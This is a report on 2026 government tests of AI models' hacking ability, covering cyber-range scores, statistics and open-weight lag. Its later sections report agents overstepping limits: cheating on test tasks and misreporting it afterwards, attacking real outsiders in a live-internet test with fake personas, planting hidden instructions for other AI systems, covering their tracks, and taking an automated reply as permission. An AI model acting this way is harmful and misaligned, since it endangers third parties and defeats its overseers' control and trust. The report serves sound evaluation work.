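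Evaluators also need to record which version of the model they tested. AISI received two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, and the newer one had twice as many successful attempts at The Last Ones as the older one. A developer that supplies a newer checkpoint for a second test may gain an advantage over a competitor whose model AISI tested only once.

### Scoring the runs and reading the transcripts

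Testers can score The Last Ones by counting complete attacks or by averaging the number of steps reached, and the two methods can give different impressions of a model. Kimi K3 completed the range once in ten attempts, making it one of the few models to do so, but on average it got only about halfway.

The steps vary in difficulty. TechInformed describes them as checkpoints in a largely sequential path, so one hard step can keep an agent from later ones it might be able to complete. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. AISI noted that such results don't show whether a model lacks the hacking skill for a particular step or can't keep a long plan going. Two models with one weakness each could get very different scores if one weakness affects an early step and the other a late one.

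Feedback during a run also affects scores. In AISI's hacking tests, agents learned whether they had completed the task, so they knew when to keep trying. McFadyen and colleagues tested the effect of such feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult questions from many subjects, but not on hacking. Repeated attempts at the exam questions raised the success rate by about 25 percentage points when models learned whether each answer was correct, and by 9 points when they did not. Such feedback probably helps most when a model is poor at judging its own work.

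Testers also review transcripts. The joint exercise produced too many to read in full, so the institutes used keyword searches, simple rules and a language model to look for problems. Seah and colleagues warn that the language model will have missed some problems and reported others that weren't there.

The reviews showed that the two models failed in different ways. Model E made the same tool call at least three times in a row in 29 per cent of its attempts, compared with 12 per cent for Model F. Model F gave up in about 40 per cent of its failed attempts under the baseline prompt, and Model E in fewer than 10 per cent. An instruction not to give up might therefore raise Model F's score but do little for Model E's.

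Reviewers have to check every developer's transcripts in the same way. If they examine one company's surprising successes more closely than another's, they will probably find more reasons to disqualify that company's successes. They also need to read failed runs, because reading only successful ones lets them remove invalid passes but miss failures caused by faulty tasks.

### Shared testing software

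AISI's open-source software, Inspect, makes it easier for institutes to repeat one another's tests. Testers can write the task, scaffold, limits and scoring rule as code that others can run. Inspect also converts models' different message and tool-call formats into a common one. AISI suggested code for this conversion in the joint exercise so that all three testing teams could run the models in the same way.

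The institutes also used CAISI's published code for Cybench and its agents, although the United States was not among the listed participants. They analysed the results with HiBayES, AISI's statistical framework, which estimates the effects of the model, the task set and each setting together, and shows how uncertain each estimate is. This helps testers avoid attributing high scores to a model's ability when the tasks were easy.

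Institutes that use the same code can still get different results. A task is harder at an institute whose network blocks a download that another's allows, and a developer can update a closed model between two tests. Other institutes can't rerun AISI's private tasks unless it shares them, and they would need the developers' permission to test closed models without safeguards. The joint exercise avoided these obstacles by using public tasks and open-weight models, but outsiders can't repeat it exactly without knowing which models E and F were.

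## What have the comparisons shown about hacking ability?

Government tests in 2026 found large improvements in AI models' hacking ability within a few months. They are much less useful for ranking the leading developers. In spring, the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic scored within three percentage points of each other on AISI's expert tasks, and AISI gave each only ten attempts at its best-known cyber range, too few to show which was better. In December, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had taken over a much better defended network, but it had not yet tested other companies' models on it.

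### The expert tasks

Before April 2025, no model could complete any of AISI's expert-level capture-the-flag tasks. A year later, AISI reported a success rate of 73 per cent for Mythos Preview, averaged over five attempts per task with up to 50 million tokens each.

AISI then tested GPT-5.5 and compared it with three other models. Digital Watch reports scores on the expert tasks of 71.4 per cent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 per cent for Mythos Preview, 52.4 per cent for OpenAI's older GPT-5.4 and 48.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

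GPT-5.5 led Mythos Preview by 2.8 points. That is smaller than the gap of about 4 points between AISI's two figures for Mythos Preview, 73 and 68.6 per cent. It is unclear why those figures differ, but AISI may have changed the tasks or repeated the runs.

GPT-5.5's lead looks just as small when counted in successful attempts. All four percentages match whole numbers of successes out of 105, which would be the total for five attempts at each of 21 tasks. If AISI used that design, GPT-5.5 succeeded 75 times and Mythos Preview 72 times. A single task that one model always solved and the other never did would produce a gap of five successes, larger than this gap of three.

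The difference between model generations is harder to dismiss. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 20 more of 105 attempts than GPT-5.4, a lead of 19 percentage points. AISI's easiest tasks can no longer reveal even a gap that large because, according to The Decoder, every leading model has solved all of them since at least February 2026.

### Ten attempts at The Last Ones

Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of The Last Ones. It did so in 3 of 10 attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, and averaged 22 steps. The next best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished.

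GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the range. Digital Watch reports that it succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, but AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 of 10 without explaining the change. AISI may have rerun the test or rescored an attempt. With only ten attempts, changing one result moves the success rate by ten percentage points.

AISI also reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. It was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, the industrial range on which the older checkpoint had got stuck, and did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

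Mythos Preview succeeded six times and GPT-5.5 three times. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for comparing small numbers of successes and failures, gives the probability that two equally good models would show a gap at least this large by chance.

The two models made 20 attempts between them, and nine succeeded. If the models were equally good, the nine successes would be equally likely to fall in any of 167,960 combinations of attempts. Mythos Preview gets six or more of the successes in 31,060 of these combinations, or 18.5 per cent. GPT-5.5 is just as likely to get six or more, so the probability that either model does is about 37 per cent. This probability is the p-value, 0.37. Researchers commonly want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as real.

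The models may still differ in ability, since a p-value of 0.37 from ten attempts each doesn't show that they are equally good. Mythos Preview would have needed nine successes against the other model's three to bring the p-value below 0.05. The same success rates over 30 attempts each, or 18 successes against 9, would have given a p-value of about 0.04. The 40 extra runs would cost about $3,400 at the $85 that AISI estimated for a full run with Claude Opus 4.6, although newer models may be more expensive.

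The same caution applies to other models that had ten attempts at The Last Ones, shown in the table below. The last column gives a 95 per cent confidence interval, roughly the range of true success rates that would fit the result.

| Model | Developer | Complete attacks | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | Anthropic | 6 of 10 | 26 to 88% |
| Mythos Preview, older checkpoint | Anthropic | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
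| GPT-5.5 (later figure) | OpenAI | 3 of 10 | 7 to 65% |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 1 of 10 | 0 to 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Anthropic | 0 of 10 | 0 to 31% |

Only the widest gap in the table is statistically significant under Fisher's exact test. The newer Mythos Preview succeeded six times and Claude Opus 4.6 never did, which gives a p-value of about 0.01. Comparing the newer Mythos Preview with Kimi K3, which succeeded once, gives a p-value of about 0.06, just above the usual 0.05 threshold.

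The newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview succeeded six times on The Last Ones and the older one three times, which on its own is weak evidence that the newer one is better. The newer checkpoint also succeeded on Cooling Tower, which makes AISI's claim of an improvement more convincing.

### The time-horizon trend and its ceiling

AISI also measures progress by time horizon. It estimated, for example, that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time on hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes. The estimate applies only to tasks similar to AISI's own and to a budget of 2.5 million tokens.

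In November 2025, AISI estimated that the time horizon of the best models was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had revised the estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Over a year, the time horizon would grow nearly threefold at the slower rate and about sixfold at the faster one.

The February estimate doesn't depend on any single model. When AISI left out one model at a time, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. AISI also calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from the results of METR, a nonprofit that tests models on software tasks. The two organisations used different tasks and slightly different sets of models, so their agreement is fairly good evidence that progress was fast.

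Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, but AISI's tasks were too short to show by how much. The longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 always solved five, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed the token limit. Models with time horizons of 12 hours and 100 hours could both get perfect scores on these tasks.

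AISI kept the low token limit partly because models succeeded so often without it that AISI couldn't calculate time horizons. The limit also keeps new results comparable with old ones, but it means the results understate what the models can do.

The human completion times are also uncertain. AISI timed experts on more than a third of its tasks, relied on expert estimates for the rest, and had only a few timings for the six longest. The evidence is therefore stronger for rapid growth up to February 2026 than for any particular time horizon after that. AISI could not tell whether the two new models were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

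### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 on 23 July 2026. NIST described the results as preliminary and based on a small set of tests. Kimi K3 did fairly well on The Last Ones but poorly on ExploitBench, the 41 tasks about weaknesses in Chrome's code engine.

ExploitBench gives credit for partial progress, from reaching the faulty code to making the program run code of the attacker's choice. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent and GLM-5.2 scored 24 per cent. But Kimi K3 did not manage to run its own code on any of the 41 tasks, and The Decoder reports that GLM-5.2 didn't either. The strongest models in the comparison did so on an average of 20 tasks.

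Kimi K3 completed one of its ten attempts at The Last Ones and averaged 17 of the 32 steps, according to a summary by the browser company Tabbit (2026). That average is close to the 16 steps of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February. AISI concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own if someone directed it to and gave it initial access. AISI had said almost the same about Mythos Preview in April, although the two models' results were quite different.

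The Decoder also reports on a CAISI analysis of American and Chinese models since early 2025. It found that models from both countries had improved, but the Chinese ones were still behind.

AISI has estimated how long the best open-weight models take to catch up with the best closed ones. It matches an open-weight model to an earlier closed model with similar scores and counts the months between their releases. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the ranges, it was closer to Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025. AISI therefore put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

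The estimate is for the best open-weight model, and others were further behind. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a five-month-old closed model on the short tasks. But on The Last Ones, a cyber range, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the best closed models at hacking. AISI treated the range results as weaker evidence because it had fewer ranges than short tasks.

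Kimi K3's results show how much the lag of Chinese models depends on the test. It completed The Last Ones, a cyber range, about three months after AISI reported the first complete attack by a closed model. On ExploitBench, it had not yet taken control of any program, while the leading American models could do so on nearly half the tasks. Judging by the range alone, Chinese developers would seem to have almost caught up.

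The lag between open-weight models and the leading closed ones matters to defenders because it is roughly how long they have before anyone can run a similarly capable model without the developer's filters, often at a lower price. On tasks that both models always solved, GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 on average and Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17. AISI cautioned that open-weight developers might not match the recent jumps in ability by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 on the same schedule.

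### Zero Energy

On 1 December 2026, AISI published results from Zero Energy, a range that simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. The range is much better protected than The Last Ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists separate sections for corporate, management and research systems, a dedicated workstation for administrators, protected internal traffic and automated security software.

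Agents had to gain administrative control of the research section with no guidance from AISI on how to do it. Unlike The Last Ones, Zero Energy has no deliberately built path to the target. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target.

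Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI spent five months building the cyber range and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. Two OpenAI models solved it the first time AISI used it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and that an unrelated technical problem cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from July, failed every time.

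The success rates don't show whether either Astra model is better at hacking, but the newer one, GPT-6.2 Astra, was faster and cheaper. Its median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The five-hour figure in many headlines comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50.

The models formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. This suggests that the models were doing more than applying familiar attacks, although models have less reason to experiment on a range with a planted path.

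The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which remain on in the public versions. The range had no human security team, so the runs don't show whether the models could have avoided or outrun one. AISI also turned off some Windows protections that didn't work well with its simulation software, and the machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users.

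A configuration error that AISI's checks missed gave the agents a further advantage. AISI had meant them to break into the network from outside, but the error let them reach internal systems from the start, though without login details. The result is therefore evidence about what the models can do once they have a foothold in a network, but little evidence about whether they could have gained that foothold themselves.

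These problems weaken the claim that the Astra models could take over a well-defended company. They weaken the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol much less, because it presumably faced the same easy conditions and still failed. Luck is also unlikely to explain the difference. Even if GPT-5.6 Sol had made only three attempts, Fisher's exact test would give a p-value of about 0.002 for three failures against GPT-6.2 Astra's 12 successes.

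AISI called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). The models might have done better with a better scaffold, a larger budget or help from a person. Even so, the range may have been easier to attack than a real network with alert defenders.

Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the test did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and perhaps likely, that the newest models could break into some British companies' networks on their own, given the security practices the NCSC commonly sees. He also expected open-weight models to match the Astra models' hacking ability during 2027. That forecast assumes a lag of four to six months, which AISI measured before open-weight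 developers had matched the year's biggest jumps.

### Jumps between generations and rankings of developers

Irregular, a private tester, found a similar jump between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra with different tasks. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, which tests models on real software and hardware. The success rate on easy challenges rose from 14 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. It rose from 15 to 30 per cent on medium challenges and from 17 to 39 per cent on hard ones. Neither model solved any challenge in the top tier. On another set of tests, which requires complete attacks, the average success rate rose from 27 to 59 per cent.

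Irregular's results support AISI's finding that GPT-6 Astra is much better at hacking than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the improvement looks smaller in Irregular's results. GPT-6 Astra always succeeded on Zero Energy, where GPT-5.6 Sol always failed, but on most of Irregular's tests the success rate roughly doubled.

Long attacks can exaggerate an improvement because an agent has to get every step right. If an agent completes each step of a 32-step attack 90 per cent of the time, with no second chances, it will complete the whole attack about 3 per cent of the time. If its success rate per step rises to 99 per cent, it will complete the attack about 72 per cent of the time. Real agents can retry a failed step, so these numbers are only illustrative. But a model that goes from never finishing a range to always finishing it may have improved more modestly at each step.

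The evidence for ranking developers is much weaker. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than Mythos Preview on the expert tasks, but the newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview did better on The Last Ones. Chance could explain either difference, and cheating can also inflate a score.

Larger gaps between developers can be meaningful despite these doubts. In July 2026, the leading American models were clearly better than Kimi K3 at exploiting weaknesses in Chrome's code engine. The result was 20 successes to none in 41 tasks, which is far too wide a gap to be luck. It applies to one specialised kind of hacking, though, and the American models' lead over Kimi K3 on The Last Ones was much less certain.

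The Zero Energy range can't yet help to rank developers, because AISI has published results only for OpenAI's models. AISI expects to test other companies' models, and plans to correct the range's configuration error and test agents from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). A model from Anthropic or Google might then do worse than OpenAI's Astra models only because the range had become harder. For a fair comparison, AISI would have to run the Astra models again on the corrected version.

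## When have tested models broken the rules, and did it differ by developer?

AISI has found agents cheating on capture-the-flag tasks, acting against real people during a test with internet access, and attacking outsiders in a simulation. The models it named all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each company had some models that broke the rules often and others that hardly ever did, and these differences were larger than any clear difference between the two companies.

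### Cheating on capture-the-flag tasks

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published on 21 July 2026, covers three models from OpenAI and two from Anthropic. AISI counted an action as cheating if it broke the task's rules or fell outside its scope, and the agent used it as a shortcut or workaround to reach the goal. The label did not imply an intention to deceive. AISI did not prompt any of the models to cheat.

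An agent in a hacking test is supposed to break into systems, so the tester has to check which ones it attacks. Some agents attacked computers other than the target, including the one they were running on. Others searched the internet for solutions or probed the testing software for the answer. Agents often tried several methods, sometimes within a single run.

To find these cases, AISI used a language model as a monitor. It read each agent's reasoning and actions, and labelled both individual actions and whole runs. Staff revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against examples of cheating that people had found. It may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats the rates as lower bounds. The Decoder gives them for each model:

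| Model | Developer | Runs with attempted cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Anthropic | 9.1% |
| Mythos Preview | Anthropic | 7.8% |

All three OpenAI models attempted to cheat at higher rates than both Anthropic models. Cloud Security Alliance's *Every Frontier Model Cheated* (2026) reports 475 runs per model, so GPT-5.4 attempted to cheat in 67 runs and Mythos Preview in 37. Together, the OpenAI models attempted to cheat in 12.7 per cent of their runs and the Anthropic models in 8.4 per cent. If every run were independent, chance would produce a gap that wide about once in a thousand times.

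But the runs were probably not independent. AISI had about 95 capture-the-flag tasks, so 475 runs would be five attempts at each. An agent that finds a shortcut on its first attempt may well find it again on the next four. If OpenAI's models cheated on every attempt at four tasks where Anthropic's never cheated, that would produce nearly the whole gap.

The monitor may also have missed more cheating by some models than by others. Opus 4.7 adjusts how much reasoning it writes for each action, and it rarely wrote any for the actions that AISI classed as cheating. AISI did not have full access to the reasoning of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In both cases, the monitor had less information to use. The rates also count a search for a published answer the same as an attack on the wrong computer. For these reasons, they are weak evidence that one company's models are more honest than the other's.

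AISI found no clear link between cheating and ability. Mythos Preview, one of the strongest models in the study, had the lowest rate of cheating, and the older GPT-5.4 had the highest. AISI concluded that the details of a developer's training, including alignment training, matter a great deal as well as ability. The study covered only five models, which is too few to show which details matter.

The rates count all attempts, including those that failed. AISI reviews transcripts by hand before it publishes capability results, and says that, to the best of its knowledge, undetected cheating has not inflated them. But it says cheating was a significant problem when another tester, METR, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol.

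When AISI accidentally set an impossible task, one agent went much further than looking up an answer and used an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert. It did no damage and leaked no information, but AISI acknowledged that it could have succeeded against less secure infrastructure.

AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious or prohibited. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* concluded that most of them would not admit wrongdoing. AISI was more cautious because some models acknowledged what they had done but described it as allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

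Reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts, didn't solve the problem either. Models often cheated without mentioning it in this reasoning. In other cases, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it anyway.

### The live-internet evaluation of July 2026

On 25 July, four days after the cheating study came out, AISI began an evaluation to compare an existing cyber range with a new one. It tested seven models in 122 runs, including 43 with Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 35 with GPT-5.6 Sol. The cyber classifiers were off, and AISI had given the agents open internet access so they could download tools.

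In the task described by OpenAI (2026) in *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*, the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a flag. Their instructions listed the networks they could attack and several systems they could not, but did not explain what they could do on the open internet.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through an anonymity network, which hides where internet traffic comes from. This was odd because the agents already had ordinary internet access, as Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* points out. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. They found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project, whose public code outsiders can help write.

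The unsanctioned activity had begun as early as 25 July, before the alert. AISI had no system for watching the agents' behaviour as it happened, which it has since begun to change, and the alert came from general network monitoring. Within an hour of it, AISI had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI also declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations and cut off internal access to the most capable models.

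Staff then reviewed all 122 runs, using automated searches and expert reading. They found 19 out-of-scope actions, meaning actions beyond what the task was meant to allow. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, across nine runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. The other five models took none in their 44 runs. Some of the tasks had faults, so it is hard to know how much of this difference comes from the models.

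Most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single Mythos 5 agent. AISI highlighted four kinds of behaviour:

- **An attempted supply-chain attack.** In this type of attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target may depend on instead of attacking the target directly. The agent tried to get malicious code into a public project and invented several people to pressure the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless.
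- **Deception of real people.** The agent contacted people directly and tried to persuade them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code.
- **Hidden instructions for other AI systems.** The agent left instructions where it expected other companies' or programmers' automated systems to read and follow them.
- **Collaboration between agents.** One agent publicly offered to work with others attempting the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and materials it had left behind.

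iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* adds that a Mythos 5 agent had deliberately published its own login details for other agents to find. It later wrote instructions on how they should coordinate.

GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions were less serious. According to OpenAI, the model used an access credential that another company's agent had left publicly accessible, and opened accounts with outside services. It also exposed a server containing attack code to the internet. Both actions were attempts to get into the simulated range, and the attack code was meant for software running there. AISI still considered the actions unsanctioned because they involved real services outside the range and were not needed for the task.

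Mythos 5 therefore took more out-of-scope actions, and only Mythos 5 tried to deceive people. But the two models' results are not entirely independent, because GPT-5.6 Sol probably found its credential among the things a Mythos 5 agent had left behind. Without that credential, GPT-5.6 Sol might have taken one out-of-scope action or none.

The most serious attempts failed mainly because people were careful. The project's maintainer spotted the malicious code and refused to accept it, despite pressure from the invented contributors. A member of the public who suspected the code was malicious opened it only in an isolated environment built for that purpose. GPT-5.6 Sol's server did not work, and there is no evidence that any outside system contacted it.

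AISI reported that some actions had limited real-world effects, but it found no resulting harm. It warned that several attempts had come close to succeeding. A less attentive maintainer might have accepted the code, and no technical barrier would reliably have stopped a more capable agent.

None of the agents escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment that separates a test from AISI's other systems. The agents explored the sandbox, but AISI found no attempt to break out or to attack AISI's systems. They reached outsiders through the internet connection they had for the test. Risky Bulletin, citing AISI's technical report, reports that Mythos 5 sometimes held back from more extensive hacking.

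There were similar incidents in tests outside government that summer. Irregular, the private tester, meant to run its hacking exercises offline and told OpenAI's models that they had no internet access. A configuration error gave them access anyway, and one model broke into a real website that had the same name as the exercise's fictional target.

Anthropic investigated four incidents in its own evaluations, in which a misconfiguration had likewise connected Claude to the internet. It then searched a large collection of transcripts for other cases. A first scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude reviewed, finding nothing else as severe. This suggests such incidents were rare in Anthropic's testing, although the search relied on one of the company's models to judge the others.

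### Did Mythos 5 know it was attacking real people?

When AISI disclosed the incident in August, it could not say how far the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world. In one passage quoted by iTnews, the agent reasoned that GitHub, a website where programmers share code, was probably "genuinely real". It still seems to have concluded that the programmers it met there were part of the test.

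Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe AISI's follow-up investigation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They took the transcript of the most serious run up to the point where the agent was about to submit its malicious code. They summarised it, as scaffolds do in long runs, and let Mythos 5 continue from the summary. Another program simulated the responses to its commands, so nothing reached the real internet.

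The researchers then edited the summary to see what would make Mythos 5 stop. They added as many as 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test, or that the internet connection was real. Mythos 5 kept attacking in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions.

They also questioned Mythos 5 directly after making the same edits. Once the summary contained about four of the additions, the model usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But being able to recognise this when asked had little effect on what it did during the task. Adding a section with an explicit instruction not to attack worked much better, though Mythos 5 still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

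The researchers put seven models in this situation, leaving out GPT-6 Astra because it too often recognised that the environment was simulated. Only Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked. Three other Anthropic models (Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) and two OpenAI models (GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) frequently attacked in situations where they would say, if asked, that an attack would harm real people.

The comparison between developers depends partly on the question asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear mismatch between answers and actions in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, all Anthropic models. Every model was also continuing from the record of a run in which Mythos 5 had already prepared an attack, so the experiment is better evidence of whether a model would abandon such a plan than of whether it would come up with one.

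Järviniemi and colleagues argue that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", meaning that it favoured conclusions that would let it carry on. For example, it often inferred that the project's maintainer was an AI agent from a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant. But human programmers who use such assistants also keep these files, so the file was no evidence either way.

The researchers listed 15 kinds of justification they considered clearly invalid and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used them most. The researchers doubt that this was due to a lack of ability, because less capable Anthropic models made fewer such errors. All the errors also supported the same conclusion, that the maintainer was simulated.

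This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. It relies heavily on what the models wrote about themselves, which may not reflect what caused their behaviour. The researchers also lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to test their suggestion that it had favoured completing tasks. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57 per cent of the runs that ended in an attack contained any explicit reasoning about real-world harm, so in many runs there was no such justification to examine.

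AISI worked closely with Anthropic on the investigation and is sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review.

### GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks

The July incident showed that an agent could attack outsiders without being told to, but not how often this would happen. AISI could not reasonably repeat the test on the live internet, so Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, built a simulation and used it to compare Astra with two earlier OpenAI models.

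In this simulation, a second language model, usually Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, read each of the agent's commands and wrote a plausible response, so no command ran on a real computer. The simulation presented the agent with a small test network to attack and internet access that seemed to have been left on by accident. The websites, software projects and maintainers the agent encountered were all invented.

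The researchers had a language model write 100 scenarios. In most of them, the agent faced a difficult hacking challenge and started from a summary of earlier failed attempts. The instructions specified the networks in scope, which did not include the public internet. In a typical case, the summary included some suggested next steps but no mention of a supply-chain attack.

The researchers set aside the ten scenarios in which Astra had most often gone out of scope in early trials. They used the other 90 to estimate how common the behaviour was, running each five times with a limit of 200 turns. They tracked how far each agent got, from researching an outside project to creating a fake identity and finally trying to deliver malicious code.

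Astra reached this last stage in 29.2 per cent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3 per cent, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). GPT-5.5 never did, although the researchers ran it on fewer scenarios. These figures include attempts that the simulated maintainer blocked. Agents sometimes ran out of turns before reaching this stage, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

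In the ten scenarios the researchers had set aside, Astra asked the operator for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, while GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 never asked. No person was there to answer, and the scaffold replied with its standard message, telling the agent to proceed using its best judgement. Astra treated this as permission in 44 per cent of runs, sometimes after noting that the message was probably automated.

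A human operator could have refused Astra's requests, so Astra might attack less often under close supervision. But many agents run for hours without a person watching, and an agent that accepts an automatic reply as approval has no effective check on what it does.

In the ten scenarios, Astra attempted to deliver malicious code in 26 of 50 runs. When the researchers added the sentence "Anything not listed as in scope is out of scope" to the instructions, it did so in 4 of 49. Vague instructions therefore account for much of the behaviour, but not all of it. Agents in the July incident also lacked clear rules about the internet.

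The main doubt about the results is that Astra may have realised the environment was a simulation. It correctly pointed out some errors in the simulation and sometimes gave the lack of real consequences as a reason to attack. If Astra would have been more careful on the real internet, the results overstate the danger. Souly and colleagues think this may explain part of the increase over the earlier models, but they could not tell how much.

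They still give reasons for concern. Astra often called the same target real at one point in a run and simulated at another, and it sometimes attacked targets it had described as probably real. It also claimed to find errors that did not exist. In one case, it counted 63 characters in a 64-character string and concluded that the string was fake. The attacks also broke the task's rules, whether or not anyone could get hurt.

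In the July incident, Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, so an agent that believes its target is fake may be wrong. Partly for this reason, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model has said it is in a simulation.

OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to Astra. In Astra's system card, which describes the model's abilities and risks, OpenAI reported that Astra stayed within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. OpenAI also reported in a safety overview that Astra was much less likely to take destructive or unauthorised actions in realistic browsing and office work.

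These findings don't necessarily contradict AISI's, because a model can behave better than its predecessor on ordinary tasks and worse on a hacking challenge that seems impossible. OpenAI measured behaviour over a wide range of work, while AISI chose one kind of misbehaviour and designed scenarios likely to bring it out. AISI also switched off the cyber classifiers, which would probably have blocked much of what Astra did.

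AISI based its scenarios on misbehaviour that it and others had already seen. A low rate is therefore weak evidence of whether a model would break the rules in some new way. AISI described finding such failures as an "urgent and open technical question".

### The same simulation with eight models

Järviniemi and colleagues later used all 100 scenarios to compare eight models from OpenAI and Anthropic, again with cyber classifiers off. They also examined why agents stopped before delivering malicious code. Some agents mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while others mainly cited practical obstacles, such as failing to set up an account.

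| Model | Developer | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
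| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Astra's rate is slightly higher than the 29.2 per cent in the September study, probably because the new figure includes the ten scenarios that the researchers had set aside. Adding Astra's 26 attempts in 50 runs on those scenarios to the September result gives about 31.5 per cent, which matches the new figure after rounding.

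The rates vary widely within each company, from 0 to 60 per cent for Anthropic's models and from 0 to 32 per cent for OpenAI's, but the simple averages are almost the same, at about 14 and 13 per cent. Anthropic would look worse in a test of only Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5, but OpenAI would look worse in a test of only Opus 5.5 and Astra.

The rule-breaking rates of OpenAI's three models rose with each generation. Anthropic's rose sharply from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5, then fell almost to zero in later models. Opus 4.8's true rate may be higher than the rate in the table, because it often reached the limit on how much text it could process before a run was over.

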